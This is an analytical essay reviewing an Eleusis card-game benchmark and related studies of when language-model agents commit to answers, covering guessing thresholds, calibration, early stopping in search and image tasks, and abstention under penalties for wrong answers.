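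The check is otherwise strict, so a guess that adds one needless condition to the right rule fails, just as a wild guess does. A translation mistake could also make a right guess count as wrong, and Louapre doesn't report how often this happened.

### Finding the rule and scoring well

The benchmark's first version, published on 9 February 2026, had 12 entries. Hugging Face later added Gemini 3 Pro, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, so the table now lists 15, though the abstract still gives 12. Gemini 3 Flash appears twice, at low and high reasoning settings.

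In the updated results, Gemini 3 Pro came first with an average of 17.3 points a round, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 17.0, Kimi K2 with 16.2 and GLM 4.7 with 15.6. GPT 5.2 Pro, GPT 5.2, Grok 4.1 and DeepSeek V3.2 all scored about 15. GPT OSS 20B and Claude Haiku 4.5 came last, with between 11 and 12. Small differences between these averages could easily be due to chance. If a model's scores typically varied by eight points from round to round, its average over 78 rounds would have a standard error of about 0.9. Every model played the same decks, which makes comparisons somewhat more precise than that, but probably not precise enough to tell whether Gemini 3 Pro is better than Claude Opus 4.5.

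The models that found the most rules did not score highest. GPT 5.2 Pro solved 97% of its rounds and came fifth. GPT 5.2 solved 95% overall, compared with about 83% for Claude Opus 4.5. In rounds with the most complex quarter of the rules, GPT 5.2 solved 81% and Opus solved 52%. Opus still scored almost two points more per round than GPT 5.2.

The GPT 5.2 models lost most of their points by waiting. GPT 5.2 Pro made 0.13 wrong guesses per round, but once it had the right tentative rule, it waited 4.6 turns on average before guessing. GPT 5.2 made 0.28 wrong guesses per round and waited 3.5 turns. Most of the other models made more than 0.5 wrong guesses per round and waited about one turn or less once they had the right rule. Louapre describes Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek R1 as reckless.

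Louapre also rescored the games without penalties for wrong guesses, to separate a model's ability to find the rule from when it chooses to guess. Under this "no-stakes" scoring, a model gets credit as of the turn when its tentative rule is first correct, whether or not it guessed then. Opus would have scored 20.5 instead of 17.0. Hugging Face reports that GPT 5.2 Pro would have gained more than 6 points, the most of any model, and passed Opus. Kimi K2 and the low setting of Gemini 3 Flash would each have gained less than 3 points.

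But no-stakes scoring relies on hindsight. Suppose a player writes down "colours must alternate" before playing the ten of clubs, when the suit rule is just as likely. If the colour rule is correct, the player gets full credit for it at that point, although a good player would have tried another card before guessing. The gain is therefore the most that better timing could earn, and no real player could reach it. The figures for delay have the same problem, because some of GPT 5.2 Pro's 4.6 turns may have been turns when it had the right rule but not yet enough evidence to justify guessing it.

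### The two-thirds threshold

Louapre gets the two-thirds threshold by comparing a guess now with waiting one more turn. If the tentative rule is right, guessing now saves the point that another turn would deduct. If it is wrong, guessing now loses 2 points. With probability p of being right, guessing now is better when

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 2 > 0,

that is, when p is above 2/3. In the example with two equally likely rules, p is 50%, so guessing before playing the ten of clubs loses half a point on average.

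This threshold is much higher than the break-even confidence for a player who must either guess or give up. On turn 11, a right first guess earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 2, so a player with no more cards to play should guess at any confidence above 9%. Waiting is attractive in Eleusis because playing another card loses only one point.

The calculation assumes that one more card would show whether the rule is right, as the ten of clubs did, but often it would take more. Louapre found that "only aces" was harder for the models than "only even ranks", because aces are rare and the models needed more evidence to confirm the rule. If confirmation takes three turns, a right guess now saves 3 points instead of 1, and the threshold falls to 2/5, or 40%. For k turns, the threshold is 2/(k + 2). A wrong guess also has some value, because the player can then drop a rule that might otherwise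 have taken several more turns to disprove.

Both of these effects lower the threshold. A well-calibrated player would therefore need at most roughly two-thirds confidence to guess, and a guess at 50% isn't always premature. Louapre's calculation doesn't include these effects or the rule that ends a round when the score reaches zero.

It also assumes that p is the player's true chance of being right. A model that reports 80% confidence should expect to gain 0.4 points by guessing now, but if its true chance is 20%, it loses 1.4 points on average.

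### Overconfident models that held back

That second case may have been common. Louapre tested the tentative rule on every turn when a model gave it a confidence of at least 5, even if the model didn't guess. When the models reported 80% confidence, their tentative rules were often right only about 20% of the time. All 12 original models were overconfident, including strong players such as Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2. GPT 5.2 was the best calibrated of the 12. GPT 5.2 Pro, which Hugging Face added later, was even better calibrated, and was slightly underconfident at confidence levels 8 and 9.

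Some of the wrong rules were too complicated. A rule can fit every card played so far and still fail on new cards if some of its conditions held only by coincidence. In one round the secret rule was that ranks repeat in pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly proposed that consecutive pairs must match in rank, but added that cards in odd positions must be spades, that cards in even positions must be diamonds, and that no rank could return later. Louapre compared the complexity of the tentative and secret rules, measured by the structure of the code for each. Most models' tentative rules were typically about as complex as the secret rules, but GPT OSS 120B's were typically 1.32 times as complex. A model that judges a rule by how well it fits past cards will be too confident in rules like Haiku's, since every added condition that happens to hold makes the fit look more impressive.

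If the models had acted on their stated confidence, they would have guessed whenever it was above 67%. Most rarely guessed below 80%. Grok 4.1 and the low setting of Gemini 3 Flash hardly ever guessed below 90%, and even at 90%, that Gemini setting guessed only about a third of the time. Louapre points out that this caution helped because it partly made up for the models' overconfidence.

This is a belief-action gap, since the models reported confidence well above the threshold and still did not guess. In this game, the models gained points by holding back. They may have applied a stricter threshold than the scoring called for, or they may have based the decision on something more accurate than the confidence they reported. Only the second explanation predicts that, among rules with a stated confidence of 90%, those the model guessed would be right more often than those it held back. Louapre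 gives the guess rate at each confidence level but doesn't make this comparison.

In Gemini 3 Flash, the gap changed with the reasoning setting. On the high setting, the model guessed more than 60% of the time when its stated confidence was 90%, about twice as often as on the low setting. It also wrote far more, reaching over 15,000 tokens a turn within a few turns, compared with 1,000 to 1,400 on the low setting. Its average score was only about one point higher, at 14.0 compared with around 13.

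Claude Haiku 4.5 often guessed when it was 70% confident, which is closest to the two-thirds threshold and would have been the best policy for a well-calibrated player. But Haiku was overconfident, so it made many wrong guesses and ranked near the bottom. The GPT 5.2 models' confidence was fairly accurate, but they waited longer than they needed to before guessing. Telling both models to wait for higher confidence would probably help Haiku and hurt GPT 5.2 Pro.

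### What the boldness index leaves out

Louapre summarises each model's timing in a boldness index, which is the points it lost to wrong guesses minus the points it lost to delay:

boldness = 2 × wrong guesses − turns of delay.

A positive index means that a model lost more points to wrong guesses than to delay, and a negative index means the reverse. Louapre suggests that a model could improve its score by moving its index towards zero.

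But an index of zero only means that the losses from wrong guesses and from delay are equal, and both can be large. A model that loses 3 points to wrong guesses and 3 to delay has an index of zero, while one that loses 1 point to wrong guesses and none to delay has an index of 1, even though the second model's timing is much better. This problem appears in the benchmark's own results when the two losses are added.

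| Model | Wrong guesses per round | Points lost to wrong guesses | Points lost to delay | Boldness index | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 0.13 | 0.3 | 4.6 | −4.3 | 4.9 |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.28 | 0.6 | 3.5 | −2.9 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (low) | about 1 | about 2 | about 2 | about 0 | about 4 |

DeepSeek V3.2 lost more points in total than GPT 5.2, even though DeepSeek looks almost perfectly balanced and GPT 5.2 looks far too cautious. Both models had an average score of 15.1.

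A model can also have an index near zero if it guesses too early when the rule is complicated and too late when it is simple, because the two errors cancel out in the index. Asking such a model to be bolder or more cautious would reduce one error and increase the other. To reduce both, it would have to get better at telling its right rules from its wrong ones.

Louapre's target of about half a wrong guess per round has a similar weakness. It comes from making the points lost to wrong guesses equal the points lost to delay, since half a wrong guess loses one point, the same as one turn of delay. But a model's best threshold is the one at which guessing slightly more readily would lose as many points to extra wrong guesses as it saved on delay, and the total losses needn't be equal at that threshold.

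The total losses are also only approximate. Gemini 3 Flash on its low setting lost about 4 points in total, but no-stakes scoring raised its score by less than 3. GPT 5.2 Pro lost 4.9, but its score rose by more than 6. The averages may treat unsolved rounds differently, or leave out turns when a model had the right rule and then dropped it.

### Is 80% confidence really 20% accuracy?

Pooling all turns could explain part of the 20% figure, because it counts a mistake again on every turn the model keeps it. Suppose a model plays two rounds and forms one tentative rule in each, both at 80% confidence. The first rule is right, and the model guesses it at once, which ends the round. The second is wrong, and the model keeps it for four turns. Counting every turn gives five reports, one of them right, for an accuracy of 20%. Counting each rule once gives 50%. The model is overconfident by 60 percentage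 points under the first method and by 30 under the second.

Louapre doesn't say which method the calibration curves use, but another chart suggests that they count every turn. That chart compares the complexity of tentative rules given a confidence of at least 5, and includes 664 to 1,219 rules per model. This is roughly 9 to 16 for each of the 78 rounds, far more than expected if each rule counted once. The calibration curves use the same cut-off of 5, so they probably make most models look more overconfident than they would if each rule counted once.

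The same method would make a cautious model look better calibrated than it is. Suppose a model reports 80% confidence each turn, keeps the right rule for four turns before guessing it, and drops the wrong one after a single turn. Four of its five reports are right, so it appears perfectly calibrated, although half of its rules were wrong, as before. GPT 5.2 Pro waited 4.6 turns on average with the right rule, so part of its good calibration may come from its slowness to guess.

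The formal guesses offer a check on overconfidence that doesn't depend on how long a model kept a rule. The low setting of Gemini 3 Flash solved around 70% of its rounds and made about one wrong guess per round. Since a right guess ends the round, only about 40% of its guesses were right. Yet it almost always reported 90 or 100% confidence when it guessed. Counting repeated turns can't explain a gap that large, so this model was badly overconfident when it guessed.

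By the same calculation, GPT 5.2 Pro made 0.97 right guesses for every 0.13 wrong ones, so 88% of its guesses were right. For GPT 5.2, the figure was 77%. These models were more reliable when they guessed, not just slower. DeepSeek V3.2 made 1.2 wrong guesses per round, so at most 45% of its guesses can have been right.

An accuracy of 40% still doesn't prove that most of Gemini's guesses were premature. Although 40% is well below two thirds, guessing and waiting are about equally good at that accuracy if confirming a rule would typically have taken three more turns. To find out whether most guesses were premature, researchers would need to estimate, for each guess, how many rules still fitted the cards and how quickly they could have been told apart by playing another card. The benchmark stores every card and every tentative rule, so the records needed for this analysis exist.

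### The limits of the benchmark

Louapre used one prompt for all the models, so the results show how they guess under a stated scoring system, but not whether a warning against early guesses would have changed their timing. There are also no human scores on the same decks, so it is hard to say whether 17 points is a good result or whether one wrong guess per round is unusually reckless, since people are often overconfident too. The benchmark has only 26 rules and three rounds per rule, so the estimates for particular rules are noisy.

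The analysis covers what the models guessed, but not how they chose their cards. A model that plays only cards it expects the game to accept may grow more confident without testing its rule properly. Later studies of hidden-rule games, such as *Failing to Falsify* (2026), examine this habit directly.

Nobody appears to have published Eleusis results for later models. The closest evidence comes from *Witness* (2026), which tested Claude Opus 5 on puzzle games with hidden rules. Opus 5 scored 63.7 when given general advice on observing and testing hypotheses, and 97.8 when given a written description of the rules instead. With the description, it solved every level in all 40 runs. So a much newer model still had major difficulty discovering the rules, but the experiment didn't measure how confident it was in its hypotheses or how soon it acted on them.

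## Do agents commit too early in other tasks?

The scoring in Eleusis sets how many points an agent loses for a wrong guess and for each turn of delay. Most tasks have no such scoring, so researchers have looked for other signs that an agent committed too early, such as how much evidence it had seen, how sure it claimed to be, and whether it chose an answer when none of the options was right. Agents often show these signs, but an agent that seems impatient may have misread the evidence or faced a question that more evidence would not have settled.

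### Searching for facts

A search agent answers a factual question by running searches, reading the results and deciding when it knows enough. In *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025) introduced SeekBench, a benchmark that grades the evidence an agent has seen as well as its answer. They tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, with a plain prompt and with a prompt containing worked examples. They also tested four search agents that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward during training. The agents worked on questions from seven existing sets, for a total of 28,493 runs.

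Each search result gets one point if it plainly concerns a single subject (clear) and one point if it seems to contain the answer (sufficient). The total is the evidence level, which is 0 for poor evidence, 1 for partial and 2 for good. GPT-4.1-mini assigned the points in the full set of runs. On a sample of 190 runs, its labels agreed well with those of human experts (Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

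Shao and colleagues call an answer overconfident if the agent gave it without ever reaching level 2, and an agent overcautious if it reached level 2 but never answered. Both terms describe when the agent answered, because nobody asked the agents how sure they were. The answer score in the table measures, out of 100, how closely the wording of an agent's answers matches the correct answers.

| Agent | Answered without good evidence | Had good evidence but never answered | Answer score |
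|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, plain prompt | 63.1% | 3.0% | 33.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, worked examples | 51.1% | 2.4% | 36.0 |
| DeepResearcher | 46.1% | 4.8% | 36.0 |
| ReSearch | 40.6% | 4.7% | 38.3 |
| ASearcher | 34.3% | 4.4% | 39.8 |
| Search-R1 | 22.6% | 18.7% | 39.3 |

The four trained agents together answered without good evidence in 35.3% of runs, a little over half the plain model's rate. Search-R1 did so least often, but in nearly a fifth of runs it had good evidence and still failed to answer. Its answer score was almost the same as ASearcher's, so its extra caution brought no visible gain.

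In an appendix to the study, Shao and colleagues report a much higher figure, saying that the trained agents answered before reaching good evidence in 76.5% of runs. They don't explain how this fits with 35.3%. The figures would agree if 76.5% were a share of only the runs that never reached good evidence, which would then be about 46% of all runs, but this is a guess about how they did the calculation. The appendix also shows that the agents answered at nearly the same pace whether or not they had reached good evidence, so the evidence seems to have had little influence on when they stopped.

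The trained agents were right 8.4% of the time when they answered early, with no supporting evidence, and 31.6% of the time when they answered with good evidence. Part of this difference may arise because searches fail more often on harder questions. If so, waiting for evidence would have improved accuracy by less than the full difference.

The evidence levels are also imperfect, because the grader judged each search result against the query that produced it. If a question requires two facts, a result can fully answer a query about one of them and reach level 2 while the question remains unanswered. Two partial results may also be enough together to answer the question. The measure of overcaution also misses agents that answer late. One agent had to find who won the first series of *Celebrity Big Brother*, and its search returned a text naming the comedian Jack Dee. The agent wrote that it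 still needed to work out which series the question meant, ran more searches, and eventually answered "Jack Dee". Neither measure counts the wasted searches, because the agent had good evidence and gave an answer.

### Uncovering a picture

MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits that computers have long recognised almost perfectly. *MNIST-PRO* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) makes the task harder by showing the agent only a square window covering about 8% of the picture. Each turn, the agent either moves the window up, down, left or right, or names the digit, which ends the task. It has 36 steps, enough to sweep the whole picture. Ten models each attempted 100 digits.

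| Model | Accuracy with the whole picture visible | Average steps before answering | Accuracy with the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V | 91% | 2.8 | 13% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 89% | 4.6 | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88% | 5.7 | 37% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 98% | 8.2 | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93% | 12.3 | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 16.0 | 23% |

GLM-4.6V named the digit after fewer than three steps and did little better than the 10% expected by chance. In a similar version of the test, it had seen 37% of the digit's strokes when it answered, compared with 48% for Qwen and 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Extra moves didn't lower an agent's accuracy score, so these models gained little by stopping while the digit was still in doubt.

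The clearest cases of early stopping come from a harder version in which two digits sit side by side and the agent has 78 steps. Toh and colleagues reviewed 1,600 of these runs and found 323 in which the agent named only one digit. In 238 of them, it hadn't uncovered any pixel of the other. These agents had used only about 15 steps, and apparently mistook the blank space beside the first digit for the end of the sequence.

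But early stopping doesn't explain the bottom row of the table. Claude Sonnet 5 looked around for longer than any other model and was right less than a quarter of the time. To find out why such models failed, Toh and colleagues assembled the glimpses an agent had already collected into one picture and asked the same model to read it. They used runs in which the model could see only the current glimpse and had to rely on its own written notes for the rest. Claude Opus 5 had uncovered 83% of the strokes in those runs but named the digit correctly only 41% of the time, compared with 76% when it read the assembled picture. On two digits, its accuracy rose from 13% to 67%. Most of its errors therefore came from failing to put together what it had seen.

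Assembling what an agent has seen into one picture can't help when the evidence is missing. Toh and colleagues gave Gemini 3.7 Flash the assembled pictures from two-digit runs by GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, again from the version with written notes. Gemini read both digits correctly 87% of the time when both appeared in the picture, and never when one was absent. Only 38% of those runs had uncovered part of both digits, so in most of them GPT-5.6 Sol had stopped too early for anyone to get the answer from what it had seen.

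Gemini 3.7 Flash's accuracy also rose with a harness that let it write and run code, from 75% to 88% on one digit and from 47% to 63% on two. Without being told to, it wrote programs that stitched the glimpses together. It also took more steps before answering, about 16 instead of 8 on one digit and 41 instead of 28 on two. Because these two changes happened together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

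Toh and colleagues call the early answers "overoptimistic stopping". That label is an inference from the agents' behavior, since the study doesn't report any confidence levels stated by the agents. An agent might stop after three steps because it has high confidence in the digit, or because it never estimates its confidence.

### Confident captures in a chess variant

In *Confident at the moment of action*, Joshi (2026) did record a model's stated confidence each turn, using a chess variant called Regent Chess. From the fourth turn onwards, a player can secretly transfer royal status from the king to another piece. Capturing the piece that holds this status wins the game. With each move, the model gave its probabilities for where the opponent's royal piece was. The software logged the true location, so Joshi could check every probability afterwards.

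In 80 games, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and inexpensive model, made 62 captures of pieces to which it had given a probability of 50% or more of being royal. If its probabilities had been calibrated, at least half of those pieces should have been royal, but only one was. That piece was among the 40 captured in a second batch of games, played as a check; the other 22 captures were in the first batch. The 95% confidence interval for the rate is 0.3 to 8.6%. Several captures may come from the same game, so the true interval is probably somewhat wider, but not nearly wide enough to include 50%.

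The evidence about other models is much weaker. GPT-5 mini was right in 2 of 14 such captures and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 4 of 8. Gemini 3 Flash was right in 7 of 24 with a short limit on its output and 4 of 10 with a longer one. The interval for Gemini 3.1 Pro runs from 22 to 79%, which is consistent with both good calibration and serious overconfidence. Joshi notes that a separate benchmark had ranked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite the worst calibrated of 15 models, so the result of 1 in 62 probably can't be generalised.

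The hidden piece was also extremely hard to find. The opponent was a fixed program that transferred its royal status at nearly random times. Once the rules no longer revealed the location, none of the predictors Joshi tried reliably beat assigning every piece equal probability, including one with full access to the game's internal state. A model could not be expected to locate the piece under those conditions, but it could still have been calibrated by giving every piece a low probability.

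The study therefore shows overconfidence in one model, but not early stopping. The model would have learned little about the royal piece by waiting, and a wrong capture doesn't end the game. It may even be a good move, since taking a rook is useful whether or not the rook is royal. Many captures weren't attempts to find the royal piece. Of 91 captures made when the model had listed at least two candidate squares, 74% took a piece on an unlisted square. In one game the model gave two squares probabilities of 70% and 20%, captured a piece on a third for ordinary tactical reasons, and won because that piece was royal.

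### Choosing between two peers

An agent can also decide too soon which peer to rely on. Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, had a model pass simple arithmetic questions to one of two peers for 50 rounds. Peer A answered correctly 60% of the time and peer B 50%. Before each choice, the researchers showed the model how often it had asked each peer and how often each had been right. They also told it in the prompt that a peer with very few attempts "may be underexplored".

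Each choice gives the agent an answer and some evidence about the chosen peer only, so an agent that stays with one peer stops learning about the other. Choi and colleagues ran the test 30 times each with Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5. All three tended to settle on one peer within the first few rounds and give it nearly every question after that, and in some runs they settled on the worse one. GPT-5 divided its questions more evenly than the other two in several settings, but it still often settled early.

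An agent can get stuck if it tries each of two peers, A and B, once and from then on always picks the one with the higher success rate. One time in five, A gets its first question wrong and B gets its first one right. A's rate is then zero, while B's can fall but never reach zero, so the agent never asks A again.

For comparison, Choi and colleagues ran UCB1, a standard algorithm that avoids this trap. In each round it picks the peer with the highest value of

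success rate + √(ln t / n),

where t is the number of the round and n is how often the algorithm has asked that peer. The added term is large for a peer with few attempts, and it grows while the algorithm ignores that peer. In round 10, a peer that failed its only question has a value of 1.52, and a peer that got four out of eight right has a value of 1.04. The algorithm therefore goes back to the neglected peer.

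Ending up with the worse peer doesn't prove that an agent committed too early, because success rates of 60% and 50% are hard to tell apart. Even after 25 questions to each, the better peer would be ahead only about 72% of the time. But Qwen often asked peer A nearly all its questions even when A was right 10% of the time and B was right 50% of the time, a difference that a few more questions to B would usually have revealed.

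In a further test, the two peers had success rates of 60% and 40%. In half of its runs, Qwen chose the worse peer in most of the last ten rounds. This fell to 23% of runs when the prompt included the UCB1 formula, and to zero when a calculator worked out the two values and Qwen only had to choose. Qwen could follow a good rule for exploring, but it didn't adopt one by itself and had trouble with the arithmetic. The models were not asked for probabilities, so the test shows that they committed early but not whether they were overconfident.

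### Incomplete requests and medical questions

People who use chatbots often leave out details of what they want and add them later. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, simulated such conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task. On average, the models performed 39% worse than when they received the full instructions in a single message. Laban and Hayashi concluded that models don't recover after taking a wrong turn in a conversation.

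A later paper, *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), describes the earlier explanation as premature assumptions, meaning that the model fills in missing details and keeps using its own version after the user supplies the real one. The later paper proposes instead that a model lacking details answers the request a typical user would probably have meant, because the alternative is to keep refusing or asking questions. The model goes wrong when the user meant something else. Rewriting the input to make the user's intent clearer recovered much of the lost performance.

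If that account is right, some early answers were reasonable guesses, and the models lacked knowledge of the user. The user can also correct an early answer, so it is premature only if asking or waiting would have led to a better result overall. We can't tell from the 39% drop whether the models answered too early, because a model could also do worse by failing to combine details from several messages, much as Claude Opus 5 failed to combine its glimpses of a digit. The experiment is also from early 2025, and the drop may be quite different in current models.

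In medicine, settling on a conclusion before there is enough information is called premature closure, and it is a known cause of wrong diagnoses. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, tested five models for it. They removed the right option from multiple-choice medical questions, so a model should have rejected all the others. The models still picked an answer for 55 to 81% of 500 questions from one set and 53 to 82% of 490 from another. On open-ended questions, they gave inappropriate answers to an average of 30% of 861 health queries, and to 78% of 191 queries that doctors had written to provoke such errors. Prompts that stressed safety lowered the rates for every model but didn't eliminate the problem.

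Removing the right option makes scoring easy, because any choice must be wrong. But the model can't order a test or wait for a later turn, so these questions measure whether it declines to answer, not whether it stops gathering evidence too soon. The format also implies that one option is right, which may lead a model to pick the closest one even when it has doubts.

A case in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) is much closer to a premature guess. The agent could order tests before making a diagnosis. The patient had a fever, a cough, worsening fatigue, breathlessness and a poor appetite. Kimi K2 Thinking immediately diagnosed septic shock caused by pneumonia, without ordering any tests. The patient actually had acute leukaemia. A routine blood count would have pointed to it, and the model had been told in its instructions that the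 cases concerned blood diseases. The evaluator considered its treatment plan for septic shock appropriate, so the model could have started that treatment and still ordered the blood count. One case can't show how common such errors are.

### How far the results can be compared

The percentages in these studies can't be used to rank the tasks, because each is a share of something different.

| Task and study | What the main figure counts | What it is evidence of |
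|---|---|---|
| Search, Shao and colleagues | Runs in which the agent answered without good evidence | Early stopping |
| Hidden digits, Toh and colleagues | Digits named correctly, alongside steps taken and strokes seen | Early stopping in some models, misreading in others |
| Regent Chess, Joshi | Confident captures that took the royal piece | Overconfidence |
| Two peers, Choi and colleagues | Runs in which the agent settled on one peer | Early commitment |
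| Incomplete requests, Laban and Hayashi | Loss of performance when details arrive gradually | Possibly early commitment |
| Medical questions, Handler and colleagues | Questions answered when the model should have declined | Failure to abstain |

In several of the tasks, models tended to keep an early conclusion. Models kept delegating to the worse peer, and chat models kept their first assumptions. Toh and colleagues found that Gemini 3.7 Flash also kept early mistakes, though it seldom stopped after a single digit. In 17 of the 39 two-digit cases they examined, it had written down a wrong digit, and in 15 of those it kept that digit in its final answer. The causes may differ, however. A model that stops asking one peer gets no new evidence about that peer, so requiring the model to ask again could help. Gemini could continue looking at the picture and still keep its mistake, so more turns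 alone might not help it.

The studies also differ in how well they can show that waiting would have been better. This is easiest in the task with two peers, because the researchers set the success rates and every right answer counts the same, so they can calculate how much an agent should explore. For search and hidden digits, they would need to copy each run at the moment the agent answered, make the copy gather more evidence and check whether its answer improved. The gain would probably vary widely between models. GLM-4.6V had seen little more than a third of the digit when it answered, so it could still have learned a lot by looking further. Claude Opus 5 had often seen most of the digit already, and would gain more from a better way of combining its glimpses.

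## Why does an instruction to guess only when confident often fail?

An instruction to guess only when confident can fail for three reasons. It may not give the model a usable threshold. The model may be overconfident, so that it meets even a sensible threshold too early. Or the model's confidence may have little influence on whether it guesses. A clearer prompt can supply a missing threshold and better calibration can reduce overconfidence, but neither helps much if the model doesn't act on its confidence.

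### Stating the penalty for a wrong answer

If the missing threshold were the main problem, models should abstain much more often once the prompt states a large penalty for a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues tested this with ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek V3.2. A right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost between 0 and 100 points. The questions came from school maths, graduate-level science and Humanity's Last Exam, whose very hard academic questions the models usually got wrong.

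The models' abstention rates and stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty rose. At a penalty of 100 points, guessing breaks even at 99% confidence, yet the models still answered almost every question. Wang and colleagues then added a sentence telling the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer, and this made almost no difference.

The older models that Wu and colleagues tested responded a little more. On graduate-level science questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 2% of the time when a wrong answer carried no penalty, 16% when it lost 4 points and 22% when it lost 8. Over the same range of penalties, GPT-4o went from 1% to 6% and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 2% to 5%.

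The models could do the arithmetic, since they declined almost every time in the game with four boxes and nothing to win. Wu and colleagues read 100 outputs from each test to see how the models had decided. The models calculated an expected value in 95 of the outputs about boxes, but in only 4 of those about science questions. All four calculations were correct.

### How much of the loss comes from overconfidence?

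Wu and colleagues next divided the task into three steps. The model answered the question, stated its confidence, and then decided whether to submit the answer given the stated scoring rule. One version listed the steps in a single prompt. Another, called prompt chaining, used a separate request for each step, and software copied the answer and confidence into the next request. The table gives average scores for six models when a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 8. A perfect score is 1, and a model that declined every question would score 0.

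| Questions | Scores not mentioned | Scores stated | Three steps in one prompt | Three separate requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.39 | 0.01 |
| Medical licensing exams | −0.62 | −0.57 | −0.60 | −0.16 |
| Graduate-level science | −3.66 | −3.47 | −3.43 | −1.31 |

Stating the scores helped slightly, and listing the steps in one prompt added no reliable benefit. Making a separate request for each step helped much more, raising GPT-4o's score on the science questions from −3.21 with stated scores to −0.05. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 also did better with separate requests. By the last request, the model already has an answer and a confidence figure, so the decision looks much more like the game with boxes.

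Even so, the average score stayed below zero on two of the three sets, worse than if the model had declined every question. Overconfidence could explain this, because a model that is too sure of its answers loses points even when it follows the scores.

Wang and colleagues provide a way to separate the two causes. They had software decide when to answer by applying the break-even rule to each model's stated confidence. A well-calibrated model would never average below zero under that rule, so any remaining loss must come from overconfidence. The table gives results on Humanity's Last Exam for penalties of 10 points or more. Scores are scaled by the penalty, so declining every question scores 0 and answering every question wrong scores about −1.

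| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that matched the rule | Score when the model decided | Score when software applied the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (thinking) | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | 15% | −0.85 | −0.17 |
| Qwen3-Next (thinking) | 94% | 49% | −0.79 | −0.37 |
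| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 62% | −0.78 | −0.46 |

GPT-5-nano lost almost all its points by answering when its confidence was low enough that it should have abstained. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, more than half of the loss remained after the software took over, so overconfidence was the larger cause. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered almost everything, and its confidence was often high enough for the rule to allow an answer, so the fact that it matched the rule more often than any other model is not evidence of good judgement.

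The share of decisions that follow the rule can also make a small gap between confidence and threshold look large. GPT-4.1-mini broke the rule in 85% of its decisions, but in those cases its confidence was on average only about 7 percentage points from the threshold. With penalties of 10 to 100 points, the threshold lies between 91% and 99%, so a model that habitually reports 90% confidence breaks the rule with nearly every answer. GPT-5-nano was about 46 points from the threshold when it broke the rule, which is much harder to explain by rounding.

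Wang and colleagues suggest that training methods and public leaderboards have not taught models to take risk into account. They also point out that a model's stated confidence may differ from whatever internal estimate it uses to decide whether to guess. If so, the mismatch between its stated confidence and its guesses would come partly from how it reports its confidence.

### Searches, challenges and bets

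A model can also be tested without deciding where its threshold should be. Whatever threshold it applies, and however overconfident it is, it should hold back more often on answers it is less sure of. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) used this idea in two of their three experiments, which compared seven models' confidence with their behaviour. The models included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

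In the experiment closest to an instruction to guess only when confident, models answered trivia questions and could use a search tool. The researchers told the models that the tool would give reliably correct answers and that they should use it only if unsure. In a separate conversation, the researchers measured each model's confidence in its answer, both by asking the model and from token probabilities. They then calculated a rank correlation between confidence and how often the model answered without searching. A score of 1 means that searches always became rarer as confidence rose, and 0 means no relationship.

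Most of the correlations were positive but well below 1. The correlations for Mistral's stated confidence and Llama's token probabilities were close to 0. Models often failed to search even when their confidence was near zero. A vague threshold can't explain this, since any reasonable reading of "unsure" includes an answer with near-zero confidence. Overconfidence can't explain it either, because inflating all the confidence figures would leave their order unchanged.

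In another experiment, the researchers told each model that its answer was incorrect and recorded whether it changed the answer. A consistent model should change its less confident answers more readily. The models did so to a moderate degree. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent, while the two Gemini 2.5 models did no better than the small open models.

In the remaining experiment, a model first forecast the answer to a question from Metaculus, a forecasting site. The researchers then showed it the market's probability, gave it $100 to bet, and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. If the model's forecast is 60% and the market's is 30%, for example, the model should expect to make money by betting on "yes". No model bet on the side favoured by its own forecast in more than 79% of cases, and the GPT models often chose the opposite side in most of their bets.

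All the models except Gemma had bet on the right side in a practice version with a fair coin, so most of them could follow the logic of a bet. But the practice version could not reveal one likely mistake, betting on the more probable outcome instead of the underpriced one, because neither side of a fair coin is more probable. If a model forecasts 60% and the market is at 75%, "yes" is more probable but "no" is the profitable bet. A model that confuses the two could pass the practice and fail the main test, so some of the inconsistent bets may be errors about betting rather than cases of ignoring a belief.

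A model's calibration was only weakly correlated with how consistently it behaved. The correlation averaged 0.17 across the experiments, compared with 0.51 between task performance and consistency. Both figures are imprecise because they are based on only seven models.

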